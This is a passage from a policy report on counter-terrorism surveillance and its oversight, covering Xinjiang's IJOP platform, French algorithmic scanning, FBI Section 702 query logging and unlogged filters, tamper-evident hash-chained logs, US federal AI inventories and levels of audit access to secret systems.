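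France permits the population-wide searches that the German ruling makes difficult. Since 2015 its intelligence services have been able to ask for an algorithm that scans telecoms data for behaviour that might be a weak sign of a terrorist threat. The French Senate's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a committee summary, explains that a separate government body runs the algorithm and the services do not see the data. If the algorithm produces an alert, the services need specific authorisation to learn who the person is, after an opinion from the CNCTR, the commission that oversees surveillance. A false alert therefore does less harm if officials reject it before anyone learns the person's name.

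On 12 June 2025 France's Constitutional Council struck down a rule that let these algorithms use full web addresses. An address can reveal what someone read or searched for, and the council found that the law lacked enough safeguards for analysing such data on a large scale. The government responded in April 2026 with a bill to restore the power. The bill covered addresses of pages related to a threat, addresses that there was serious reason to think people were using for a threat, and addresses whose technical features revealed a threat. The second category could include searches with suspicious keywords, which a student writing about jihadist propaganda might also type.

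The bill gave the CNCTR 45 days, instead of 72 hours, to examine a new request involving web addresses. If the commission gave no opinion in time, the algorithm could not start until France's highest administrative court had ruled. The National Assembly had added a clause treating a significantly changed algorithm as a new request. The Senate committee supported the bill but removed that clause, proposing instead a seven-day period for examining renewals. Without the clause, a service could more easily have won approval for a narrow algorithm and then broadened it. In *Amendement n°CL21*, Iordanoff, Amirshahi and other Green members of the National Assembly objected to the category based on technical features, calling it particularly broad, but their amendment failed.

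The bill became law as *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026*, ten days after the Constitutional Council ruled on it. The final provisions on algorithms may differ from those the committee examined in May, so that version alone does not show which web addresses the services can now use.

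## Documented use against dissidents and minorities

Some governments have used watchlists, file matching and automated flags to find peaceful people. A convincing case needs evidence that the system flagged someone, that the person had done nothing violent, and that officials harmed the person because of the flag. Few sources can provide all three on their own.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
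|---|---|---|
| Leaked official file | Whom officials flagged and what they did next | Someone may have forged it, or leaked only part of it |
| Reverse-engineered software | What the software looks for and what it tells officials to do | The code does not show how often officials obeyed |
| Forensic traces on a phone | That someone attacked the phone | The traces often do not identify the attacker |
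| Court finding | What happened to one person, after both sides could be heard | The court may have to guess at what the police keep secret |
| Company disclosure | What users asked a product to do | The company chooses what to publish |
| Testimony | What officials did to people, and how they worked | Witnesses seldom know why a system chose someone |

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where leaked files, software and testimony all describe the same system.

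### What the Xinjiang platform collects and flags

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that gathers data on Xinjiang's residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. It is central to a counterterrorism campaign that the government began in 2014 and greatly intensified from late 2016, mainly against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a German security company, reverse engineered it.

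The platform receives data from street cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It also uses records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. When officials visit people's homes or stop them in the street, they add details including height, blood type, bank account and religious practice. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number.

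The app lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Any police force might take an interest in one of them, people who know welding and how to make explosives. Others are people who went on the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone or seldom use their front door. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. A person can come under investigation because a relative has a new phone number.

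It is unclear how much of this is AI. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents about the platform, described it to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement. Human Rights Watch found mostly simple rules, such as one that orders an investigation if a car's driver is not its registered owner, but its researchers never had access to the central servers, where more advanced analysis could take place. The rules they found were still enough to put a large share of the population under suspicion. A ban on self-learning criteria, like the one the EU's top court imposed on passenger screening, would not have affected those rules.

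### From a flag to a camp

When the platform flags someone, it sends an official an "investigative mission". The official questions the person or their relatives, fills in a form and reports whether the police should look further. At checkpoints, the app can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Alim, a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch that he moved around freely for a week after the police released him, then set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. An officer said they updated the list every day and advised him to avoid public places.

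Others were sent to guarded camps that the government calls vocational training centres. A spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture titled "List of IJOP Trainees" covers more than 2,000 of them and records why officials detained each person and in which batch the platform had selected them. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes the entry for a woman it calls Ms. T, whom the platform flagged for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. The researchers called the number and reached her sister.

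Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions on the Aksu list. They did not allege that any of these people had committed, supported or planned violence. About four in five of them were detained because a relative had shared forbidden material or been detained for terrorism or extremism. Entries for other people mention studying the Quran, travelling to another city, switching a phone off repeatedly and being born after the 1980s.

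The list is probably genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 immediate relatives on it, and two of its nearly 200 identity numbers also appear on an official court blacklist. The researchers searched a database of court verdicts for 20 people whose crimes the list mentions and found none of them, but the database is far from complete. Each entry gives only a sentence or two of reasons, so officials could have left out other evidence, but they probably would not have recorded a phone call from a sister and omitted a bomb plot.

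Leaked internal bulletins show the practice on a larger scale. In June 2017 Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, reported how officials had acted on about a week's flags from four areas in the south of the region, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
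| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Outcome not given | 419 | 2% |
| **Total** | **24,412** | |

Officials checked these names before acting on them, but their review can have cleared very few people. When European officials reviewed automated flags on airline passengers in 2019, they forwarded about one in five, and only for a closer look. The officials in Xinjiang detained two in three and apparently intended to detain many of the rest. According to ICIJ, among the reasons they gave for not detaining everyone were that they could not find some people and that others had died and someone else was using their identity cards.

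The standard for detention explains much of the difference. Another bulletin, about people from Xinjiang who had applied for documents at Chinese consulates abroad, ordered the arrest at the border of anyone "for whom suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out". Almost nobody can prove that they will never become a terrorist. In a third bulletin, Zhu reported that nearly 1.9 million Uyghurs had used a file-sharing app called Zapya and that 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. Even if all 32 were terrorists, they made up only about one in 58,000 users, yet officials had orders to screen every user.

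It is harder to say how many people would have stayed free without the platform. An official who had worked with it told Human Rights Watch that each area had arrest quotas, which he and his colleagues met by detaining drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they thought lazy. This is one anonymous account, but if it is typical, officials would have found people to detain anyway, and the platform mainly helped them choose faster.

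### Phone searches in Urumqi

Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, also made residents install an app that used cryptographic hashes to search their phones for exact copies of forbidden files. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed the police's master list of about 50,000 files and search results from nine months in 2017 and 2018. The app had searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found matches on about 1,400 of them.

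The police labelled the listed files "violent and terrorist". Of the roughly 1,000 different files that the app found on phones, 57% were common religious material, including readings from every chapter of the Quran. Only about 9% were violent and 4% called for violence. Of the flagged phones, however, nearly 42% contained violent or gruesome material, and 12% contained common religious material. The file and phone counts can differ this much because one person with a full set of Quran recordings adds more than a hundred files but only one phone.

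The count of phones better shows whom the police flagged than the count of files does, and it is less damning. It still does not show that 42% of the owners were dangerous, because the list's gruesome material included videos of killings by Mexican drug cartels. Human Rights Watch could not identify files on almost half of the phones.

The evidence that the list is authentic is unusually strong. Two other organisations had separately extracted hashes from apps that the Xinjiang police used. One of them, the New York Times, had found hashes at border crossings that matched all but 29 of the files on the leaked list. A forger would have needed to copy tens of thousands of entries from software that the police had distributed.

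The consequences for the phones' owners are less certain. A former detainee said that a 60-year-old cellmate had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, and that he was sentenced to six years in prison for it and she to three. This is second-hand testimony about one family, although forbidden recordings also appear in leaked lists as a reason for detention.

### The Chinese government's justification

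The Chinese government argues that it faced a serious terrorist threat and ended it. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, a 2019 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes thousands of attacks between 1990 and 2016. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and two months later a car and bomb attack on an Urumqi market killed 39. The government says there have been no terrorist incidents in Xinjiang since 2016. Its embassy in London told the Guardian that the training centres were preventive, that trainees kept their personal freedom and that the leaked documents were "pure fabrication and fake news".

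The threat was real, since Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013 and other Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. The claim of success is much harder to judge because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region. A fall in attacks would not show that the platform had found the right people, because locking up hundreds of thousands of people would probably reduce most kinds of violence even if officials had chosen them at random.

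The denial that the leaked documents are genuine is unconvincing. In its assessment of Xinjiang, the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) judged a number of them highly likely to be authentic. It based no finding on these documents alone, and it interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities there. The office concluded that the abuses may amount to crimes against humanity. China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" (WorldECR, 2022).

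The government says that since 2014 it has arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities, which suggests how broad its target was. Under regional rules, an "abnormal" beard or a veil counts as extremism, according to South China Morning Post's *‘China strikes hard at terrorism’*. Using the platform to find every man with such a beard would be repressive even though it followed the rules.

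Much of what officials did in Xinjiang seems to have broken Chinese law. The constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve arrests, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that either was involved in the camp detentions. Police need a warrant and a specific criminal case to search a suspect's phone, and using WhatsApp was not a crime. An auditor could have found serious violations by checking officials' conduct against the constitution, but no one outside the Communist Party had the power to act on them.

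### How the platform watched its own officials

The app logged the location of the officials who used it whenever they submitted information, scored them on the tasks they completed and let supervisors follow their progress. Officials needed a superior's approval to open a person's full profile. In a country with independent inspectors, an agency might present these features as safeguards against misuse.

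In Xinjiang, commanders used records to help make sure that officials carried out the campaign. The police ministry answered only to the Party, so nobody outside the chain of command saw these records. Officials had reason to fear a bad score because those considered disloyal were detained during the campaign, and officials from ethnic minorities were at particular risk.

Some people benefited from false records. The official who described the arrest quotas said that he and his colleagues later began asking leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and write that everything was fine once he said yes. The official was not sure whether they did this out of conscience or exhaustion. A better log, with a recording of each interview, would have exposed these officials and probably led to more villagers being sent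 to the camps.

The records eventually helped outsiders, but only because someone leaked them. Without the police's list of search results, Human Rights Watch could not have counted the phones police searched in Urumqi.

By 2019 officials were also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China, often under coercive conditions. This is an example of the drift that Ní Aoláin described.

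### Moscow, El Salvador and ChatGPT

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. A police anti-extremism unit found pictures of his protest on Telegram, and officers arrested him in the metro a week later. Nobody suspected him of violence, but a Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

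In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin could not prove directly that the police had used facial recognition to identify and find him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court inferred that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how the police had identified him so quickly. The inference is reasonable, but a log would have shown whether the police used the technology. The ruling had little practical effect because Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022 and stopped carrying out the court's judgments.

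Spyware is easier to detect after the event. NSO Group, an Israeli company, says it sells its Pegasus software only to government agencies, to fight terrorism and serious crime. Pegasus can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything, then copy messages and switch on the microphone. In *Project Torogoz* (2022), the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab and the campaign group Access Now confirmed infections on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. Many worked for news outlets that were investigating the government.

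The traces on the phones are strong evidence of who the victims were but weaker evidence of who attacked them. Citizen Lab found an operator that worked almost exclusively inside El Salvador, which suggests the state was involved. The Salvadoran government denied being a customer of NSO. If a government agency was responsible, the abuse was very different from Xinjiang's mass screening, because someone had to choose each journalist individually.

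In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help with a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. The design resembles the passenger screening that European states use, but adds ethnicity as an explicit criterion. The disclosure is good evidence that somebody was interested in such a tool, but not that anyone built it. It also covers only people who used an American company's product, which a careful security agency would avoid for such work.

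### Whether unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition

Individual cases cannot show how common political use is. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) looked for a pattern across China by comparing more than 9,000 episodes of local unrest, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government procurement contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition for public security in the quarter after unrest in their area.

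Simply comparing unrest with police purchases could mislead, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a larger budget for cameras. The economists therefore also used weather data, since protests are more likely on fine days and sunshine has no obvious direct effect on what a police department buys. The link between unrest and purchases remained. They also found that fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less, which suggests that the technology helped the authorities prevent protests. Companies that won these contracts went on to produce about 50% more software products over two years, so repression may have helped the industry grow.

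The first result is more convincing than the second. Authorities that buy cameras after a protest may also hire informers or arrest organisers, which makes the effect of the cameras difficult to isolate. News reports miss many protests, especially where censorship is strict, and contracts show what an agency bought but not whom it watched. The study also covers unrest in general, so it cannot show how often officials justified a purchase as counter-terrorism.

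### What the cases leave open about states with working courts

In Xinjiang and Moscow the authorities treated peaceful conduct as a security matter, and the people they flagged had no effective way to object beforehand. The journalists in El Salvador did not know anyone was watching them. Outsiders discovered most of what is now known, usually years later.

The same technology may produce different results elsewhere. Human Rights Watch argues that privacy laws, independent courts, free media and civil society help to expose and check surveillance in democracies, even though surveillance can weaken democratic institutions too. That is plausible, but Xinjiang lacked all of these safeguards, so it is impossible to tell from that case which matters most. Having courts is not enough, since Turkish courts convicted many people largely for using the messaging app ByLock. Democratic governments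 can also write broad categories of suspicion, as the United States did in the memorandum NSPM-7.

Comparing countries by their number of known abuses is not very useful, because a country whose inspectors publish their findings may appear worse than one that hides everything. Reviewers learned of the FBI's improper searches for protesters' communications because the searches left records that people outside the bureau could examine, whereas in Glukhin's case judges had to infer what the police had done.

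## Logs and inventories: recording what officials search and which systems exist

A published inventory lists an agency's AI systems, while a log records each search or change as it happens. A traveller could learn from an inventory that the border agency gives passengers risk scores, and an inspector could learn from a log which officer looked up that traveller's score, when and why. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between records from a system, which show how it ran, and records about it, which cover things such as its purpose and design.

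### What a useful entry holds

Suppose Dana Ruiz runs a medical charity in Denver and organises protests against an American war. She exchanges emails with a doctor abroad whose account the US government monitors. If an FBI analyst searches the stored messages for Dana's name, a useful log entry would record the search terms, the date and time, the analyst's identity, the reason for the search and who approved it.

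Software can record the time and search terms automatically, but the analyst has to supply the reason for the search. A reviewer can do little with "terrorism inquiry". An entry such as "The doctor told another suspect on 3 May that Ruiz would ship the timers" would be far more useful, because the reviewer could open that message and check.

A good log also records refused requests. The FBI's deputy director must personally approve certain searches about politicians, political groups and journalists. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that a former deputy director, Paul Abbate, said he had turned down several, but the bureau could not supply examples because it records only approvals. The Inspector General recommended recording refusals too. The FBI objected that this would take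 resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The Inspector General's argument is stronger, because a reviewer who sees only approvals cannot tell whether the deputy director ever turns a request down.

Legal duties to keep logs often do not cover intelligence work. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, but its national-security exemption excludes many of the systems that matter most here. Since 2018, however, American law has required a record of every term used to search one large intelligence collection for a citizen or other U.S. person. A 2024 law also requires the FBI to record the date of each such search, who ran it and a written statement of the facts behind it.

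### Exposing later changes with chained hashes

Someone who can edit a log can remove evidence from it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. One described staff changing records in bulk to meet performance targets, then changing them back after the audit. Engineers can make such edits detectable with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from data that platforms also use to find exact copies of a file. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

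| Entry | What it records | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, analyst 114 searches for a phone number | 0000 | a91c |
| 2 | 09:15, analyst 207 searches for Dana Ruiz | a91c | 5e07 |
| 3 | 09:31, analyst 114 searches for an email address | 5e07 | c3d8 |

Suppose analyst 207 later replaces Dana's name in entry 2 with another name. The altered entry produces the hash 71b4, but entry 3 still contains 5e07, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch. To hide it, the analyst would have to write 71b4 into entry 3, which would change entry 3's hash too.

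An analyst with full control of the log could make that change too, and rebuild every later entry to make the chain consistent again. Someone outside the agency therefore needs to keep a record of the hashes. If a court receives the latest hash every evening, it will hold c3d8 from that day, and the rebuilt log will not match. Deleting entry 3 would be detectable for the same reason. The hash reveals no names to the court, so an agency can hardly object that sharing it would reveal secrets.

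Chaining does not help if the analyst enters a false reason or uses a tool that makes no log entry. The most serious known gap in the FBI's logs came from a tool that made no entries.

### The FBI and Section 702

The best-documented test of logging as a safeguard against misuse concerns a searchable database that does not depend on AI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad for counter-terrorism and other intelligence purposes, and compelled US communications companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the rules about once a year but did not approve individual targets. In 2024 the FBI received material on only about 3.7% of the targets, but that material includes messages Americans sent to those targets.

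A query searches this stored material for a name, phone number or other term. The FBI needs no warrant to query Dana's name, but the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design the query to retrieve little else.

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who review the FBI's queries, found many that FBI staff had made without the specific facts this standard requires. These included queries about people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020, people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

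Much of the improper searching was probably careless. Until 2021 the FBI's software included Section 702 data by default, so an agent who searched several databases at once could break the rules without knowing it. A batch tool also let staff search a long list of names under one justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries. Other staff misunderstood the standard. Careless searches still harm protesters whose messages are read, but the causes affect which remedies are likely to work.

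The reforms began after the surveillance court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The court noted that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already required written reasons for queries about U.S. persons, while the FBI did not.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff had to give a reason before reading the results of a query about a U.S. person, but could choose one from a menu |
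| June to August 2021 | Staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, and a lawyer had to approve batches of 100 or more queries |
| Autumn 2021 | Staff had to write the reason in their own words |
| March 2022 | The deputy director had to approve queries about politicians, political groups and journalists |
| June 2023 | The FBI introduced escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| September 2023 | Staff had to write the reason before running the query, and a lawyer had to approve every batch |
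| April 2024 | A new law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every query about a U.S. person, and the Justice Department to audit all of them within 180 days |

The FBI began requiring staff to write their reason before running a query because some had found ways to read the results without giving one. So far, it has let only lawyers, not other supervisors, approve queries about U.S. persons.

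### How far the number of queries fell

The FBI has reported far fewer queries about U.S. persons since 2021, but its figures come from two counting methods. The older method counted every search. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that the newer one approximates the number of U.S. persons whom staff searched for, so ten queries on one person's name count once. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

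| Reporting year | Older count | Newer count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | No longer used | 57,094 |
| 2024 | No longer used | 5,518, incomplete |
| 2025 | No longer used | 7,413, incomplete |

Counted by the newer method, the number of queries fell by about half from 2022 to 2023. Comparing the 200,000 for 2022 with the 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of more than 70%, but the 2022 figure was counted by the older method. The last two figures are incomplete because they leave out searches that the FBI did not treat as queries.

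The year 2021 is also a misleading starting point, because FBI staff ran very large batches of queries in its first half for one investigation into foreign hackers who were trying to compromise American infrastructure. These batches account for most of that year's increase. The newer method gives 852,894 queries for 2020. The number fell by 86% from 2020 to 2022, compared with 96% from 2021 to 2022.

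### What each control contributed

The opt-in requirement has the clearest effect. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change with a three-month period earlier in 2021, found a "precipitous decline" in queries and saw no other apparent explanation. At least two other factors may have contributed, since lawyers had begun approving large batches that June and the hacking investigation may have inflated the earlier count. The opt-in probably still caused much of the fall, because it removed most of the accidental queries. It would not stop an analyst who wanted to read Dana's emails, because the analyst could opt in.

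Lawyer approval, the loss of a batch tool and staff caution could each explain part of the fall in improper batch queries. Reviewers attributed tens of thousands of improper queries to batches between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when every batch began to need a lawyer's approval, they have found only two batches that failed the standard. But staff now run very few batches, with five in spring 2025 compared with 51 in spring 2022. In September 2023 the FBI also cut off access to Section 702 data through the database whose batch tool had caused much of the problem.

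Written reasons did little while staff could choose them from a menu, as FBI staff already could when they searched for the protesters. After the FBI required reasons in the searcher's own words, the share of reviewed queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after April 2024. New guidance and compulsory training were introduced at about the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to written reasons alone. Written reasons more clearly help with later review, because a reviewer who asks about a query months afterward no longer has to rely on the analyst's memory.

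Approval of individual queries and audits of all queries both began in April 2024, so the counts cannot separate their effects. Of the 68 queries about U.S. persons that failed the standard in the following year, 37 contained typing errors and 13 were too broad, usually because the analyst forgot to apply a limit that a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked sufficient facts. This pattern is what one would expect if lawyers were stopping most unjustified queries and analysts were then making mistakes when typing the approved ones. Audits cannot prevent the queries they review, but the Inspector General credits oversight with exposing the earlier abuses.

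The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single reform. The FBI could have made this possible by introducing each control in some field offices before others. Since June 2023, one mid-sized office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 queries, including those about foreigners. Comparing its error rate with those of similar offices for the period before April 2024 might still be informative.

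### The government's case

The government reports high compliance. The National Security Division reviewed 9,089 queries about U.S. persons from the year after the 2024 law and found 127 improper, a compliance rate of 98.6%. About half of those 127 met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule, such as the requirement to obtain approval. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts the rate at 98.9% and adds that reviewers check every query the FBI identifies as concerning a U.S. person.

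The FBI's disciplinary records also suggest that most mistakes are innocent. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the bureau decided more than 800 cases of improper queries and found negligence in six. In one of these, an employee labelled a query about a U.S. person as one about a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason.

That employee's trick exposes a weakness in the compliance rate, which covers only queries that FBI staff labelled correctly. Reviewers sampled more than 11,000 queries labelled as concerning foreigners and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, concerned U.S. persons. One user following outdated guidance ran 37 of those queries. The full audit would have missed all 66. The Inspector General accepted the division's judgements without rechecking individual queries, and the division depends on logs that the FBI sends it.

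The government also worries that its controls now deter legitimate searches. FBI employees told the Inspector General about "audit fatigue", and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". Several officials feared that agents could miss a threat by not running a query the rules allowed. If the doctor's emails to Dana discussed a bombing, an analyst who avoided the paperwork might never read them.

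This concern is plausible but poorly measured. None of the employees who run queries told the Inspector General that they were reluctant to do so, although they had heard of others who were. People may hesitate to admit such reluctance to an inspector. Nobody at the FBI, the National Security Division or the Inspector General's office had analysed why the number of queries fell. Many of the queries that were no longer run would have found nothing. The FBI could learn more by taking a random sample of investigations in which nobody ran a query and asking experienced lawyers how often one would have been justified and useful.

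In a survey of 100 people by Chappidi and colleagues, 58% said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those thought the change was positive. Twenty-two percent said employees had changed their behaviour, in some cases by becoming more careful, and 23% said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. The respondents came from an online panel, and many worked in commerce or finance, so these percentages probably don't apply to an intelligence agency. They still suggest that an agency should expect some evasion and check for it.

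Just Security argues that a warrant requirement is the answer to audit fatigue. A judge would decide in advance whether an agent could read an American's messages, and the agent would risk nothing worse than a refusal. The House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement by a single vote in 2024. Such a requirement would protect people better than a log because it could stop a search, but it would protect Dana only if the software identified the search as needing a warrant.

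### Searches that left no record

In about August 2024, the National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main Section 702 database. An analyst could open the messages of a foreign target, such as the doctor, choose Dana from a list of people in contact with the doctor, and read the messages involving her. The software did not treat this as a query, so it did not log it or require a reason or a lawyer's approval, and the auditors had no record to examine.

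The division later concluded that using the filter was a query under the law. It told the FBI to switch the filter off, which the FBI did in early 2025. The FBI then changed the software to record each use and switched the filter back on later that year. The division's lawyers have no access of their own to the database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it and had found problem features that way before.

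The division thought most of the filter searches would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a query an analyst had already run. This is only partly reassuring, because if the first query concerned the doctor, nobody had needed to justify looking for Dana. The division acknowledged that filter searches about U.S. persons had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. It could not check individual cases because the software had kept no history.

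The 2024 and 2025 totals are therefore minimum figures, and the compliance rate covers only logged queries. The missing searches could number a few hundred or many thousands. No one can say how many of them concerned protesters or journalists, although the division's investigation found no sign that staff had used the filter for such sensitive queries.

The FBI apparently still used a second filter after it had dealt with the first. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cites press reports that the surveillance court issued a classified opinion in March 2026 about a similar FBI tool, and that the NSA and the CIA had such tools too. The Justice Department had apparently accepted the FBI's use of its tool. According to WIRED's reporting, summarised in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), the court objected that such filters let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, reasons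 or records the law requires. It still approved the surveillance for another year.

The government has not published the opinion, so outsiders cannot tell how often analysts used the filters or what the agencies said in their defence. The 180-day deadline for releasing it passed on 13 September 2026. On 24 September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the director of national intelligence appeared to be withholding it. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, and on 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion.

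Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but the collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, which for the reported March order means up to a year after the court issued it. The statute's rules and the court's oversight still apply to those orders. Once they expire, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target unless Congress revives the programme. For now, the programme continues under a court opinion that criticises the searches and that the public cannot read.

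The first filter shows that reviewers can find a gap in a log and have it closed, but the second suggests that they may find the next gap late or accept it. Neither episode shows that senior officials wanted to spy on dissidents, so the FBI's record is better evidence of how logging works against carelessness and individual misuse than of how it would work against a government that intends abuse. Such a government could choose which tools create log entries and which court rulings the public sees.

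### What public AI inventories reveal

Since 2020 a presidential order has required US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, excluding classified ones. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that independent audits have found substantial underreporting. Still, people can learn from the inventories about systems they might otherwise never hear of. The 2025 release, for example, included the Passenger Security Assessment Model, an AI system at the Department of Homeland Security. In the entry, the department warned that bias might lead the model to flag some kinds of travellers more than others. But *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the entry listed no one who checks those flags.

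Das and colleagues compared the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The number of entries rose from 710 to 3,611, but it was often hard to follow a system from one year to the next. Entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers matched them by title and description and checked uncertain pairs by hand.

How much an agency must disclose depends on how it classifies its own system. In 2025 agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed uses that they called high-impact. Of the 272 uses matched across the two years that agencies had said affected rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top category in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these to "not high-impact", a label that required no explanation, and they gave none for 18. Some of the changes may have been correct, because the definitions had also changed. But where the rules did require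 an explanation, the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries.

Agencies also changed their answers about systems whose classification stayed the same. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score was a risk score, and the department said its errors could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for an individual. In 2024 the department listed bias and false positives as risks and described a way to contest the outcome. In 2025 it listed only false positives, no longer included country of origin among the demographic features, and stated that the law precluded an appeal. It did not explain any of these changes, and it retired the system in July 2026. Someone challenging a decision from 2024 would need the 2024 entry, and might not know that it differed from the later one.

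Das and colleagues recommend giving every inventory entry a permanent identifier, keeping old answers visible and requiring a reason for each reclassification. This log of changes would be inexpensive to keep and would expose quiet revisions, but an agency could still leave a system out or describe it inaccurately from the start.

Even a perfect public inventory would probably have missed the FBI's filter, which was part of an intelligence database and did not need AI. Agencies could give the surveillance court a classified inventory of every function in such databases that can retrieve a person's messages. An inspector could then try each function on a test account and check whether an entry appeared in the log.

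## Audit access: letting outsiders inspect and test a secret system

An inspector can look for unlogged functions in a classified database only if the agency lets the inspector use the database. Audit access ranges from reading a policy document to examining a model's internal workings, and each level exposes different faults.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a border agency runs a system called Beacon, which gives every airline passenger a score from 0 to 100. Officers question anyone who scores above 80. The agency's rules forbid scoring people on religion. Beacon has five faults that outsiders do not know about:

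- A software bug swaps the day and month in some birth dates, so Beacon confuses some passengers with suspects.
- An officer has looked up a journalist he dislikes.
- The model has learned to add points when a passenger orders a halal meal.
- An informant with a grudge has falsely told the police that a shopkeeper attended a training camp.
- The rules add 30 points for organising a strike, which the country's law treats as terrorism.

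| Level of access | What the inspector gets | Faults it can reveal | Faults it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rules, design papers and the agency's own test results | The strike rule | The other four, unless the agency has already found and recorded them |
| Logs | Who searched for whom, when and why | The search for the journalist | The bug, the meal effect, the informant's lie and any search that made no log entry |
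| Live search interface | The ability to search real records | The bug, if the inspector compares records with passports | The meal effect, which is hard to notice in individual cases, and the lie |
| Test cases | Scores for invented passengers | The meal effect, and the bug if the test includes suitable birth dates | The search for the journalist and the lie |
| Model and training data | The code, the model's internal numbers and the past cases it learned from | Why the meal matters, and who labelled the past cases | The search for the journalist and the lie |

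The higher levels of access do not include the lower ones. For example, an engineer with a complete copy of the model but no logs would not learn about the journalist.

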